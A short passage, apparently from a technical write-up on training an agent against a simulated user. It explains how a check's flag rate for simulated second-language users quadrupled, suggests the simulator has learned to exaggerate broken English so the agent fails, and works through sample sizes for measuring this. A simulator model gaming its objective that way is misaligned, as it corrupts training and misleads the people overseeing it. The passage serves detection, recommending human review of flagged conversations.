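The overall flag rate has hardly changed, but the rate for simulated second-language users has quadrupled. If the check still flags only 5% of real second-language customers at the later steps, the simulator has probably changed rather than the check. It may have learned that broken English makes the agent fail and started to exaggerate it. Someone needs to read a sample of the flagged conversations, because discarding them would hide any exaggeration and loosening the check would let it through.

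Estimating the rate for a small group takes several steps of data. At 512 conversations per step, a group that makes up 2% of conversations provides only about 10 per step, but 256 over 25 steps. With 256 conversations, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 25%, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 5%.
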